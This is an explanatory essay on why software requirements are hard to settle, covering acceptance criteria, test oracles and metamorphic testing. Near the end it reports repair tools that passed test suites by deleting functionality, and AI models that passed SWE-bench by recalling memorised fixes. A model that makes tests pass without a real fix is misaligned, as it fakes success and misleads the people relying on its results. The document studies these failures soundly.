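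There is therefore no fixed multiplier for deciding how much to write down before work starts. A better guide is probably how much other work will depend on the requirement. A coding agent that misreads the rule on two-digit years can redo one function in minutes, whereas the FBI had spent more than three years and most of $170 million before it went back to defining the purpose of its case system.

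## Whether requirements can be complete before work begins

Several well-known software engineering papers argue that for many systems nobody can settle the requirements before building begins, however carefully they work. That would limit how far anyone can apply an obvious lesson from the Virtual Case File, which is to settle the requirements before paying anyone to build. If the papers are right, someone who hands a task to a contractor or a coding agent often can't write down everything they will care about, and more effort at the start would only help up to a point.

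Whether requirements can be complete before work begins depends largely on what "complete" means. A useful test is that a specification is complete if the requester would have no good reason to reject any result that satisfies every line of it.

### The argument against complete prior specification

The argument that requirements cannot be complete before work begins rests on three premises. People learn part of what they want by seeing results, design choices raise new questions, and a system in use changes the activity it serves. People can therefore discover some requirements only once the work is under way or the system is in use.

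Brooks (1987) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that clients, even with an engineer's help, cannot specify a modern software product completely, precisely and correctly before trying some versions of it. They usually don't know which questions need answers, and they find it hard to imagine how a program will behave when it runs. Even an instruction to make the software work like the old manual system is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that.

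In *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, Boehm (2000) used "IKIWISI" to mean "I'll know it when I see it". He contrasted this attitude with the "good old days", when requirements came before design and had to be complete, consistent, traceable and testable. People who grade the output of AI systems show something like IKIWISI when they revise their criteria as they read.

Some preferences that clients state only after seeing a design must have existed all along, and a better interviewer would have found them. A payroll manager who asks for payslips that list every deduction, and then dislikes a page with nineteen of them, might have objected to long lists earlier if anyone had asked. But a preference can also form in response to a particular design, in which case no interviewer could have found it beforehand. Brooks wrote from experience and offered no measurements that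 would separate the two cases. The surveys of practitioners don't separate them either, since they show that incomplete requirements are common but not that they are unavoidable.

The premise about design choices has clearer examples. In 1982 William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued, in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, that building a system can change its specification in two ways. First, the available technology may force a change. Suppose a specification calls for a stack, a store from which a program always removes the most recently added item. If programmers build it as an array, a fixed-size block of memory, the stack may have a maximum depth that the specification never mentioned. The requester then has to decide whether that limit is acceptable.

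A design choice may also suggest a feature worth adding. Programmers who need a search command for a text editor might reuse an existing routine for matching patterns. If the routine also handles wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, the requester may decide to include them. A very careful author could have stated the maximum depth of the stack in advance, but it is harder to see how anyone could have listed every feature that would turn out to need little extra work.

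Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A rational design process*, reached a similar conclusion about the whole method of deriving a program systematically from a precise statement of requirements. In an earlier version of the paper, they compare this ideal to the way mathematicians derive theorems from axioms in published proofs, and say that software engineers can never achieve it. The comparison helps their case, because mathematicians rarely discover a proof in the order they publish it.

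The remaining premise is that requirements can change after delivery. Lehman and Ramil (2003) state in *Software Evolution* that developing, installing and using a system changes both the application and its setting. Brooks noticed the same thing in users who like a program's basic function and invent new uses for it, as people did with spreadsheets. Requesters who don't know what they want can find out by looking at a result, but even a specification that was complete at delivery may be incomplete a year later.

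### Lehman's three types of program

These premises don't apply equally to all software. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman (1980) classified programs by how they relate to the environment they run in, which helps show which tasks can be completely specified.

The specification of an *S-type* program determines everything the program must do. Lehman's examples include finding the lowest common multiple of two integers and placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. According to Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), programmers may later make such a program faster or clearer, but they must not change the output it gives for any input.

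The requirements for sorting a list of numbers can be complete before work begins. The output must contain exactly the items in the input, each the same number of times, and no item may be larger than the one after it. Given 3, 1, 2, 1, the only correct answer is 1, 1, 2, 3. Anyone can check this without knowing why somebody wanted the list sorted. Both rules are necessary, since without the first, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

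A *P-type* program solves a real-world problem by approximation. Lehman's example was chess. The rules are fully defined, and a program could in principle find the best move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer can do that in practice, so programmers use shortcuts and judge them by how well the program plays. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog post that shares its title with Lehman's paper, quotes him as writing that the problem statement "can now, in general, no longer be precise". Expressions of Change instead describes the problem as one that people may state precisely. Chess fits the second description better, but under either one the specification doesn't determine whether the solution is good.

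Weather prediction, which LLM-Coding's *Lehman's Software Classification* lists as P-type, is a clearer example. A forecasting program starts from a limited number of measurements and applies simplified equations to them. It could solve those equations exactly as its specification requires, and so pass verification, but predict a dry day when it rains. Its developers will then want to improve it even though the problem has not changed. Pryce (2017), in *Lehman's Categories of Software Systems*, marks the boundary of the type by saying that a P-type program does not affect the world it models, just as the forecast did not affect the rain.

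An *E-type* program mechanises a human activity and becomes part of that activity. Expressions of Change gives three sources of pressure to change such a program. First, stating the problem requires opinion and judgement, which may prove mistaken once the program is in use. Second, the program alters the habits and expectations of the people around it. Third, the world changes independently of the program.

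Payroll has all of these. Somebody has to judge whether paid leave counts towards the hours that earn overtime, and governments change the tax rules. The program itself can also cause a change. Suppose it rounds arrival times to the nearest quarter of an hour. Staff will soon notice that they lose no pay by arriving seven minutes late. The employer was content with the rule when it described how people already behaved, but now wants a different one. The program still follows its specification, and nobody misunderstood the original request. Lehman wrote that a program of this type may be "formally correct but useless", or may breach its specification and yet serve people well enough.

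The specification determines what counts as correct for sorting, but not for forecasting or payroll. A forecast is judged against the actual weather, and payroll by whether the employer, the staff and the tax office can work with the results. The standard for payroll also changes as they adapt.

Even sorting is S-type only while people agree on the order. *Applying “Laws” of Software Evolution* (Schwab, 2024) classifies basic Unix commands as E-type because so many people use them. Sorting surnames shows why this is reasonable. Swedish dictionaries put Å after Z, while an English reader would probably look for it under A, and no theorem about sorting can determine which order a telephone directory needs. A program's type seems to depend on agreement between the people involved as much as on the code.

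Lehman also claimed that programs in real use need continual change or become steadily less useful, and this became one of his laws of software evolution. The early work relied on data from an IBM operating system and a few other systems. Critics questioned both the data and the word "law". Lehman and Ramil replied that they could now refute some of the objections, but conceded that a shortage of data limits the statistics. Lehman's three types of program do not depend on those statistics, but his claim about continual change partly does.

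### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973) made a stronger claim about town planning in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*. They distinguished the "tame" problems that science handles well from the "wicked" problems of social policy, which nobody can describe definitively. Their list of the properties of wicked problems, reproduced on the wiki Libarynth, includes the lack of a stopping rule. A city trying to reduce crime never reaches a state in which the problem is solved, so its planners have no completion condition to meet and stop when the money or the political support runs out.

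Lehman's E-type programs also have no final version, but for a different reason. They keep changing largely because the program and its surroundings affect each other. Rittel and Webber's planners can't finish because people in a plural society disagree about what would be fair, so that no policy is simply correct or false. Imagine a town in which nothing ever changed. Its residents could argue forever about whether a new road had been a good idea. A payroll program in the same town would probably reach a version that nobody needed to alter. (The two claims do overlap, since Lehman thought that stating an E-type problem takes judgement, and people's judgements differ.)

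A solution to a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation", with no opportunity to learn by trial and error, whereas Lehman described software as a sequence of releases, each of which can correct mistakes in the last. A firm can correct a payslip much more easily than a city can remove a motorway. Each release can also have its own completion condition, so work on it can finish while the system continues to change.

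O'Reilly's *Requirements change*, a section of a software engineering textbook, applies Rittel and Webber's idea to large software systems and concludes that their requirements are bound to be incomplete. That conclusion seems right for a system like the FBI's, whose users had to agree on a new way of working, but it overstates the difficulty of most smaller tasks, where a result can be clearly wrong and someone can try again.

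### Stable domains and the price of a custom payroll

Brooks allowed for exceptions. Programmers routinely used tools that generated sorting programs from a description of the problem, and some systems for differential equations let users state the equation and then chose a solution method from a library. He doubted that the approach would spread, because the problems ordinary software handles are seldom so neat.

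Brooks's own account of payroll suggests that people can sometimes create the stability they need. Studies in the 1950s and 1960s found that firms would not use ready-made payroll packages because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s firms used such packages widely. Brooks attributed this to the falling price of computers, since he thought that neither the packages nor the firms' needs had changed in a way that could explain it. A firm buying a $2 million machine in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program, whereas a firm buying a $50,000 machine did not, and changed its payroll procedure to suit the package.

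This weakens the argument against complete specification, because many requirements that firms had treated as fixed were preferences they would drop to save money. A firm can make an existing specification good enough by accepting what it describes. Someone in the firm still has to decide which habits to give up and judge whether the staff will accept the change.

### Prototypes and repeated releases

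Brooks's main remedy was the prototype, a trial version that performs the central functions of the planned system so that the client can react to it. This addresses the difficulty of knowing what one wants before seeing it. But prototypes typically don't handle exceptional cases or invalid input. A payroll prototype might produce a correct payslip for someone who worked a normal month but not handle someone who left on the twelfth after a backdated pay rise. The client may approve the prototype without considering the second case.

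Prototypes may also help because they make people think through the problem twice. Berry and Wing (1984) observed that teams had produced good software both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. In each case, the real implementation was the second time people had thought carefully about the problem, and Berry and Wing suggested that this might matter more than anything else the methods do. If so, a requester who cannot build a prototype may get some of the benefit by working through the task on paper, though this won't show how the program feels to use.

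Brooks also recommended growing software in small steps, an idea he credited to Harlan Mills. The program runs from the beginning, even if it only calls empty parts, which the developers then fill in one at a time. Brooks reported that student teams could grow much more complex systems in four months than they could build in the ordinary way. That is his impression of his own classes, but the method has a clear advantage over a single prototype when developers also put the early versions into use. The employer in the rounding example, for instance, could learn about the late arrivals only after staff had used the program for a while.

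A written specification is still useful. Parnas and Clements recommended that designers try to follow the ideal process anyway and write the documents it would have produced, so that the software appears to have come from a precise statement of requirements. These documents misrepresent the project's history, but they give the next person something definite to check a change against.

### Cutting a task until its condition is clear

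Lehman also gave the reply most relevant to bounded tasks. He asserted that people can always divide a large system until they could write every part as an S-type program. They may then treat each part, for the moment, as complete and correct. If he was right, the argument against complete specification applies to whole systems but not to the pieces a requester hands out.

Each cut works by taking a question out of the task, and the person who made the cut then has to answer it. Suppose a manager wants a payroll system that "pays people properly" and divides the work as follows:

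| Task after the cut | What a worker can now check | What the manager still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate tax from gross pay, using this year's table | Each result matches the table | Who will notice when the table changes |
| Pay only staff on a fixed monthly salary | Everyone on the list receives the right amount | Who pays the others, and what happens when someone changes contract mid-month |
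| Round arrival times to the nearest quarter of an hour | Each time has one correct rounding | Whether the rule is fair, and how staff will respond to it |
| Produce payslips of at most ten lines | The number of lines | Whether a ten-line payslip is clear |

The manager also has to make the parts fit together. One part might calculate overtime by the week and another tax by the month. Both could pass every check even if nobody had decided how to handle a week that begins in March and ends in April. In terms of Jackson's formula, someone has to show that the specifications of all the parts, together with the domain assumptions, imply the original requirement, and a worker who sees only one part cannot show this.

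Schwab says that dividing an E-type problem means deciding which problems to solve, when today's choice affects what people will want solved next. He links Lehman's types to stages in an engineer's career, from junior engineers who implement definite specifications to senior engineers who find the problems worth solving. A coding agent asked to calculate tax from a table has a junior engineer's task, however capable it is, and the manager has kept the senior engineer's task of finding the problem. If the manager also asks the agent to divide the work, checks on the separate parts will not show whether it divided the work sensibly.

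## Acceptance criteria and the definition of done

Each of the payroll manager's tasks came with something a worker could check. Software teams usually write such checks as *acceptance criteria*, the conditions a particular piece of work must meet before someone accepts it. Many teams also keep a *definition of done*, a list of conditions that every piece of their work must meet. For the payslip task, a limit of ten lines would be an acceptance criterion. A requirement that another programmer review the code would belong in the definition of done, because it applies equally to the tax calculation.

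### What each list is for

The definition of done is part of Scrum, a popular way of organising work in which a small team produces something usable in cycles of a month or less. Schwaber and Sutherland (2020) describe it in *The Scrum Guide* as a formal account of the quality the product needs. The team can't release an item that doesn't meet the definition, or even present it at the review near the end of the cycle. The item goes back on the backlog, the ordered list of work still to do. Teams working on the same product have to share a definition.

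Schwaber and Sutherland don't discuss acceptance criteria. *A Simple Example Of A Definition Of Done* (2021) describes them as conditions for satisfying a user, customer or other stakeholder, and as an optional but common addition to Scrum. In *Scrum Guide Expansion Pack*, Jocham, Coleman and Sutherland (2025) add that a team that runs into trouble during a cycle may change an item's acceptance criteria but may not weaken the definition of done. For instance, the payroll team could agree with the manager to accept twelve-line payslips, but could not skip the code review.

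Teams don't always keep acceptance criteria out of their definitions of done. *On the Benefits And Problems Related to Using Definition of Done* (Kopczyńska, Ochodek and colleagues, 2022) covers 24 teams' definitions, with 143 conditions in total. Nine of these spelled out an acceptance criterion, such as being able to sort a table by all its columns, which looks like a condition for a single feature.

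### Readiness and undone work

Some teams also keep a *definition of ready*, a list of conditions an item must meet before anyone starts on it, such as having acceptance criteria and a rough effort estimate. Scrum has no such list. Schwaber and Sutherland treat an item as ready when the team can get it done within one cycle, so readiness depends on what "done" includes. If a team adds a security test to its definition of done, an item that would previously have fitted into one cycle may now be too big. A strict definition of ready can bring back the demand for complete requirements before work begins, which many projects can't meet.

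*Undone work* is whatever a team still has to do before release after an item has met its definition of done. Suppose a team has no realistic data for testing speed, so it leaves speed out of the definition and plans to test it before release. Ten features can then count as done although nobody knows whether any of them is fast enough, and the team may find all the problems in the same week. XOAP's *Definition of Done*, a company's published list, includes the heading "Deficit for Release", under which a team records release conditions it can't yet check. The work remains after the team records it, but the record stops people from mistaking "done" for "ready to release".

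### An invoice export that passes every check

Suppose an online invoicing service plans a feature described in one line: users can export their invoices as a CSV file. CSV is a plain-text format for tables, with commas between the values, which spreadsheet programs can open. Each company that uses the service has an account, and several of its employees can sign in to it. The team and its customer agree on four acceptance criteria:

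1. The invoices page has an Export button that downloads a CSV file.
2. The user chooses a first and a last date, and the file contains every invoice in the account issued from the first date to the last, and no others.
3. The file has one row per invoice, with its number, issue date, customer and total.
4. If there are no invoices for those dates, the file contains only the column headings.

The team's definition of done has six lines, modelled on common conditions in the lists that Kopczyńska and colleagues collected:

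1. At least one other programmer has reviewed the code.
2. All unit and integration tests pass.
3. The feature meets its acceptance criteria.
4. The documentation is complete.
5. The feature runs in the test environment.
6. No known defects remain open.

To make the second acceptance criterion easier to test, the team turns it into a *Given-When-Then scenario*, a short example that describes a starting situation, an action and the expected result:

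> Given an account with invoices issued on 10 February, 10 March and 10 April
> When the user exports invoices from 1 March to 31 March
> Then the file contains only the invoice issued on 10 March

A tool such as Cucumber can run this text as a test. Programmers write a small function for each kind of line, and the tool matches each line to its function by the wording. Here the first function puts three invoices into a test database, the second signs in as a user and requests the export, and the third opens the file and fails the test if its rows differ from the expected ones.

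The customer can read the scenario but probably not the functions, and the functions contain decisions that the scenario leaves out. The programmer has to decide who "the user" is, and signs in as the account's owner. The invoices need a time as well as a date, so the programmer sets them all to noon. The customer has agreed to the wording without knowing about either choice.

The programmer then writes an export that finds the invoices by account number and date, puts them into a file and sends it. All the tests pass, a colleague reviews the code, and nobody knows of any defect. The feature meets all four acceptance criteria and all six lines of the definition of done, but it has three serious faults.

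Sales staff on this service can normally open only the invoices they wrote themselves. The export gives them every invoice in the account, as the second criterion literally requires. The tests missed this because they ran as the account's owner, who is allowed to see everything.

**Time zones.** The service records times in UTC, the international reference time. When a user in Auckland issues an invoice at 9 a.m. on 1 April 2026, it is still 8 p.m. on 31 March in UTC, so the export dates the invoice 31 March and puts it in the March file. New Zealand's standard tax year ends on 31 March, so the accountant may report the income in the wrong year. The second criterion doesn't say which time zone determines an invoice's date, so it doesn't settle whether this export fails. The early wording of the 50-year rule had a similar gap.

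The program looks up the customer's name separately for each invoice, and each lookup takes about 2 milliseconds. Nobody notices the delay on the test account, which has 12 invoices. The service's largest account has 40,000, so the lookups would take about 80 seconds. The server cuts off any request after 30 seconds, so that customer can't export all its invoices at once.

A careful reviewer might have spotted any of these, but the definition of done requires only that a review take place. Its line about defects is similarly weak, because a team that looks less carefully for them can satisfy it more easily.

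### Which faults another criterion would catch

Once someone has thought of these faults, each is easy to write a criterion for. For permissions, the team could require that the file contain only invoices the user can open on screen. For time zones, it could add a scenario that expects the Auckland invoice in the April file. For large accounts, it could require a complete file within two minutes for an account with 100,000 invoices. Somebody has to choose both numbers, but the team can look up the size of its largest account.

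The time-zone scenario and the size limit can stay with the export. The permissions condition probably belongs in the definition of done, since almost any new feature could show people data they shouldn't see. Schwaber and Sutherland expect teams to inspect their definition at the end of each cycle, when they can add such a line. But a team that adds one after every failure will end up with a long list. In the survey by Kopczyńska and colleagues, 61% of respondents with an opinion said their definition had at some point been too extensive.

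Some faults are hard to predict but show up quickly in a trial. A spreadsheet program set up for German usually treats the comma as a decimal sign and expects semicolons between values, so it may put each row of a comma-separated file into a single column. A team without German colleagues might never think of this, but a German accountant would see it within a minute of opening the file.

Other problems appear only after people have changed how they work. Suppose office staff start using last week's file to decide which customers to remind about unpaid invoices, and remind some who have since paid. The file was correct when they exported it, so no criterion about its contents would have caught the problem, and nobody could have observed the habit before the export existed. Modern Analyst's *Definition of Done* gives a related example, in which a team builds and tests a new feature following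 best practices, but users struggle because they are unsure what it has changed.

Jocham and colleagues therefore suggest also giving an item *outcome criteria*, which describe its intended benefit, preferably in measurable terms. They recommend choosing the measures before the benefits are due, to avoid biased readings of the results. For the export, one criterion might be that accountants stop asking for invoices by email within three months. The team can't check this on the day it finishes the code, so it works better as a test of whether the request was a good idea than as a condition for stopping work.

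### What studies of these lists have found

There is little research on definitions of done. According to Kopczyńska and colleagues, Silva and colleagues searched the literature before 2017 and found only eight relevant studies, four of which mentioned benefits. Teams applied their definitions at different levels: a single item, a cycle, a release or a whole project. The most popular conditions concerned verification and validation, and compliance with regulations, according to *A questionnaire on the use of the definition of "done"*, which briefly summarizes the review. Silva and colleagues also surveyed 20 practitioners, 80% of whom had written their definition down.

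The survey by Kopczyńska and colleagues is much larger, with 137 practitioners from 45 countries answering in 2020. The 24 respondents who shared their lists relied heavily on checks of the work process. Of the 143 conditions in those lists, 29 concerned tests, 15 code review, 15 acceptance criteria and 12 documentation. Only one list mentioned regulations, unlike in the earlier review, but that review's eight published studies could easily overrepresent regulated industries. Just seven conditions concerned non-functional requirements, such as speed and security, so the invoice team's list isn't unusual in overlooking them.

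Most respondents (93%) called the definition of done valuable to their project. Among those with an opinion on each benefit, 93% said it had helped them complete work items and 90% said it had ensured that activities other than coding took place. Fewer (76%) said it had reduced the number of bugs released, and only 32% said it had saved time on manual testing. Definitions of done therefore seem best at stopping people from forgetting a step.

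The same respondents reported many problems:

| Problem with the definition of done | How often it occurred | How often it did significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Some conditions were difficult or slow to meet | 77% | 33% |
| Team members understood it differently | 76% | 40% |
| Some conditions were difficult or slow to check | 75% | 27% |
| Some conditions were imprecise | 70% | 47% |
| Some conditions were missing | 66% | 44% |
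| Some conditions were impossible to check | 65% | 30% |
| Nobody had written it down | 47% | 48% |

Something is wrong with the harm figures, because the one in the last row is higher than the frequency. Kopczyńska and colleagues define both columns as shares of everyone who gave an opinion, and a problem can't do significant harm in more projects than it occurred in. Perhaps they calculated the harm figures only from the projects that had the problem. The frequencies also need care, because they include problems that respondents considered minor or even helpful.

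One respondent submitted the condition that automated tests "are written". Kopczyńska and colleagues suspect the respondent meant that the tests should exist and pass. They also point out that the condition gives no number, so a single test would satisfy it. Read literally, the condition could also be met by a test that fails.

None of this shows that a definition of done improves software. The survey measured opinions rather than defects, had no comparison group, and recruited partly through online groups for people interested in agile methods. Another 139 people abandoned the questionnaire, most of them after the first question. Respondents who reported more serious trouble with unclear, uncheckable or unwritten conditions were less likely to report a drop in bugs reaching users, but the correlations were weak and can't show which caused which.

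### The story as a reminder of a conversation

The one-line description of the export is a *user story*, a statement of something a user wants. Agile Alliance's *The Three C's* credits Ron Jeffries with proposing in 2001 that a story consists of a card, a conversation and a confirmation. Jeffries explains in *Essential XP* that the card has just enough text to identify the requirement and remind everyone what the story is. The customer communicates the requirement by talking to the programmers, and she tells them what she wants by describing how she will confirm that they have done it. Those descriptions become acceptance tests. O'Reilly's *Stories Are Promises for Conversation* takes its title from Alistair Cockburn's phrase for a story, which expresses the same idea.

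Notes can connect the conversation to the tests. O'Reilly's *Acceptance Testing User Stories* recommends jotting test ideas on the back of the card as they come up and turning them into full tests later. For the export, a note such as "try it as a sales clerk" would have been enough to expose the permissions fault.

The claim that the written story is only a reminder is right about the card, since nobody could build the export from one line without guessing. It is less convincing about the story as a whole, because Jeffries writes that the customer and the programmer settle the final details of what the programmer needs to do when they work out the acceptance test. If so, the tests are a specification made of examples. He also reports that longer documents have almost never been ideal in his experience, but he offers no study that compares them with conversation.

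Conversation also has weaknesses. People forget what they agreed, or leave, as happened repeatedly during the work on Django's date bug, and talking produces no record for settling later disputes. It evidently doesn't guarantee a shared understanding either. In the 2020 survey, 76% of respondents had colleagues who understood the definition of done differently, although most respondents worked in Scrum teams, which meet daily.

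Still, a team loses a lot when it hands over only the text. Jeffries was describing Extreme Programming, a method in which the customer works on site with the programmers. The customer might mention that her sales staff compete for commission and mustn't see one another's invoices. A programmer who heard this would probably restrict the export, even if the story didn't mention it and nobody wrote a criterion or test for it.

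Acceptance criteria from a team that talks can therefore look more complete than they are, because the people who meet them know things that the criteria omit. If the same team gives its four criteria to an outside contractor, the contractor's export can pass all of them and be much worse. A good contractor would ask who is allowed to see what. A coding agent might not ask, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues found, and could well build the faulty export. Teams can write more of the background into specification files for their agents, but the customer would have to realise that the rivalry among her sales staff was relevant.

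## The test oracle problem and what passing tests shows

The invoice team's tests could find faults only in cases where somebody had decided what the export should contain. Nobody had decided what it should contain for a sales clerk, so every test passed even though clerks could download one another's invoices. A *test oracle* is any procedure that determines whether a program's output on a given input is correct. An oracle can be a formula, an older version of the program or a person looking at a screen.

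*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the *oracle problem* as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. A computer can generate inputs and run a program on them, but a person has to judge the results unless someone has automated the oracle too.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates the test oracle problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that those divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Anyone can run the function on 1900 and see that it returns "false", but to know that "false" is correct, they need the rule, an old calendar, or the word of someone they trust. A tester who remembered only that leap years are divisible by 4 would report a bug in a correct program.

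### When nobody knows the right answer

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* dealt with software that lacks a usable oracle. Lecture slides by COINSE, a software engineering research group, call a program non-testable if nobody can write an oracle for it, or if finding the right answers would take impractical effort. Most scientific programs have this problem because people write them to get answers they don't already have. Other programs produce more output than anyone can practically check. The slides also count a program as non-testable if its testers misunderstand it, as Jensen misunderstood the rule on two-digit years.

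*Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes a system that applies medical rules to data. Each rule can pass, fail, produce a warning or not apply. The researchers could generate random inputs that led to different results, but could not say which result was correct for a randomly chosen input.

Testing is still useful without a complete oracle. Weyuker pointed out that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the correct one. DevelopSense, a testing consultancy's website, quotes her and gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72. Cosines never exceed 1, so the program has a bug. An answer of 0.5 would also be wrong, but it would pass this check.

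### Where expected answers come from

According to *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020), Barr and colleagues divide the literature into specified oracles, derived oracles, implicit oracles and cases with no automated oracle.

A *specified oracle* is based on a description of what the program should do, such as the leap-year rule, so it is only as good as that description. An oracle that applied the invoice team's second criterion perfectly would still have passed the export that showed clerks more than they should have seen.

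A *derived oracle* takes its answers from other information about the system, such as its documentation or the results of an earlier version. EPFL Graph Search, a university reference site, gives the example of regression tests, which check that a change hasn't altered behaviour people already rely on, on the assumption that the earlier behaviour was right. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* describes PANKTI, a tool that observes a program in live use and automatically turns what it did into expected answers. This saves much work, but it can preserve bugs. Tests made from the answers Django's date function gave in 2017 would have passed only if "69" meant 2069, which is the fault Jensen reported.

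An *implicit oracle* requires no knowledge of what the program is for. For example, almost no program should crash, so a tester can feed a program millions of random inputs and look for crashes. This won't find a wrong date or a leaked invoice.

In the remaining cases a person decides whether the output is correct, and people can disagree. Much of the research on oracles assumes that each system has a single true oracle, even if nobody has fully written it down. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls that assumption unreasonable, because one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. A language model could also judge the output, and *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* proposes trying this on the grounds that models have probably learned the relevant medical standards. This seems risky when a similar model wrote the program,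 since both may have learned the same mistake.

### Comparing a program's answers with other answers

Testers often make do with a *partial oracle*, which can judge only some inputs or detect only some errors. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names differential testing and metamorphic testing as the most influential ways to get one.

*Differential testing* runs two programs that should behave alike on the same input and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one program has a fault, but someone still has to find out which. Both programs may be wrong even when the results match. For example, two leap-year functions that check only for divisibility by 4 will both incorrectly return true for 1900.

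*Metamorphic testing* runs a program on related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. Suppose a tester has no table of sines to check a sine function against. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, the tester can run the function on 1 and on π − 1 and compare the outputs, without knowing that both should be about 0.8415. If the outputs differ by more than a rounding error, the function is wrong.

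Some wrong programs also pass this check. A program that drops the minus sign from every negative answer passes because sin(x) and sin(π − x) are equal, and they stay equal when both lose their sign. The relation sin(−x) = −sin(x) exposes this bug, because the program returns 0.8415 for both 1 and −1 when it should return −0.8415 for −1. But a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both relations. The tester can catch that program with sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, which follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

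| Wrong program | sin(x) = sin(π − x) | sin(−x) = −sin(x) | sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine with the minus signs lost | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Always returns 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Returns sin(5x) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The program in the last row passes every check and is still wrong. It gives the textbook values at 0, 30, 90 and 180 degrees, but at 45 degrees it returns −0.7071 where the answer is 0.7071. These relations don't prove that a function is the sine, but in practice they would catch many of the mistakes people make, since nobody is likely to write sin(5x) by accident.

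Both methods would have helped the invoice team somewhat. For a differential test, the team could sign in as a sales clerk and compare the export with the invoices the clerk sees on screen, which would expose the permissions fault. A metamorphic test could check that the March and April files together contain the same rows as one file for both months. The export with the time-zone fault would pass this test, because the Auckland invoice would appear in both the March file and the combined file.

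### Why a finite test suite leaves so much open

Suppose a team tests its leap-year function on 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000, and all four answers are right. A function that treats every multiple of 4 except 1900 as a leap year would pass the same four tests but be wrong about 2100.

The tests settle little by themselves. If the function has to handle the years 1 to 9999, the team hasn't tested 9,995 of them, and each has two possible answers. That leaves 2^9,995 different functions that pass (a number with more than 3,000 digits), only one of which is correct. Adding another thousand tests would still leave 2^8,995.

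People still learn something from passing tests because they combine the results with assumptions about the program. If the function is three lines long and its author knew the rule, it probably treats 1900 and 2100 in the same way, so a correct answer for 1900 is good evidence about both. Code coverage can show which parts of the program the tests never run, but it doesn't supply the correct answers for those parts.

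The assumption is much weaker if the author changed the program until the tests passed. The tests then helped select the program, so passing them no longer shows that an independent attempt got the right answer.

GenProg, one of the best-known early tools for *automatic program repair*, took a program with a failing test and tried edits, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the code, until some version passed the whole test suite. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. In 2015 Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined the patches and judged that GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of the 105.

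The testing set-up was partly at fault, because it had accepted many patches that did not produce the right output even on the tests. But most of the reported patches amounted to deleting functionality. For example, if a program crashes while saving a file, removing the save step stops the crash, and the suite will pass if no test opens the saved file. Qi and colleagues then built a repair tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg. Researchers call a patch *overfitted* to the tests if it passes them without repairing the general behaviour.

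Coding agents should overfit less often than GenProg because they read the bug report, and their training on human code makes a sensible repair far more likely than a random deletion. The old results therefore give no estimate of how often agents overfit. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, provide better evidence.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each problem pairs a bug report or feature request with the human-written change that resolved it. The agent receives the report or request and the old code, but never sees the tests that score its patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others pass both before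 and after the human fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A test suite used in this way can reject a patch that solves the problem or accept one that doesn't. OpenAI's reviews have mostly looked for unfair rejections. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three working independently on each. They looked for tests that only one particular solution could pass, descriptions that allowed several solutions, and tests that failed because of the computer's set-up. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the result as a subset of 500 problems with suitable tests and clear descriptions.

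The screening left many faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later estimated that 5 to 10% of the 500 problems were invalid. OpenAI's own audit of February 2026 suggests a higher figure. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. This is not the error rate of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with and did not audit the other 362. The faulty problems it found number about 82, or 16% of the 500.

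In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One report was a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show the types that programmers had written for their variables. The human who made the change put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although it doesn't appear in the report. An agent could therefore meet the request in full and still fail at the import, before any test checked the program's output.

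In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one human change to SymPy, a mathematics library, resolved three reports about the same function. Agents were given only one of those reports, but the tests covered all three, so agents often implemented the described fix correctly and still failed the tests.

An agent can also pass such tests because it saw the answer during training. One Django problem requires a setting called `edit_only` that the report doesn't name. While working on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, evidently because these were in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark,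 and Epoch AI now rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI had recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents, with a researcher checking their conclusions, then found 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while experienced engineers found 249, or 34.1%. The problems again included tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out what the tests required.

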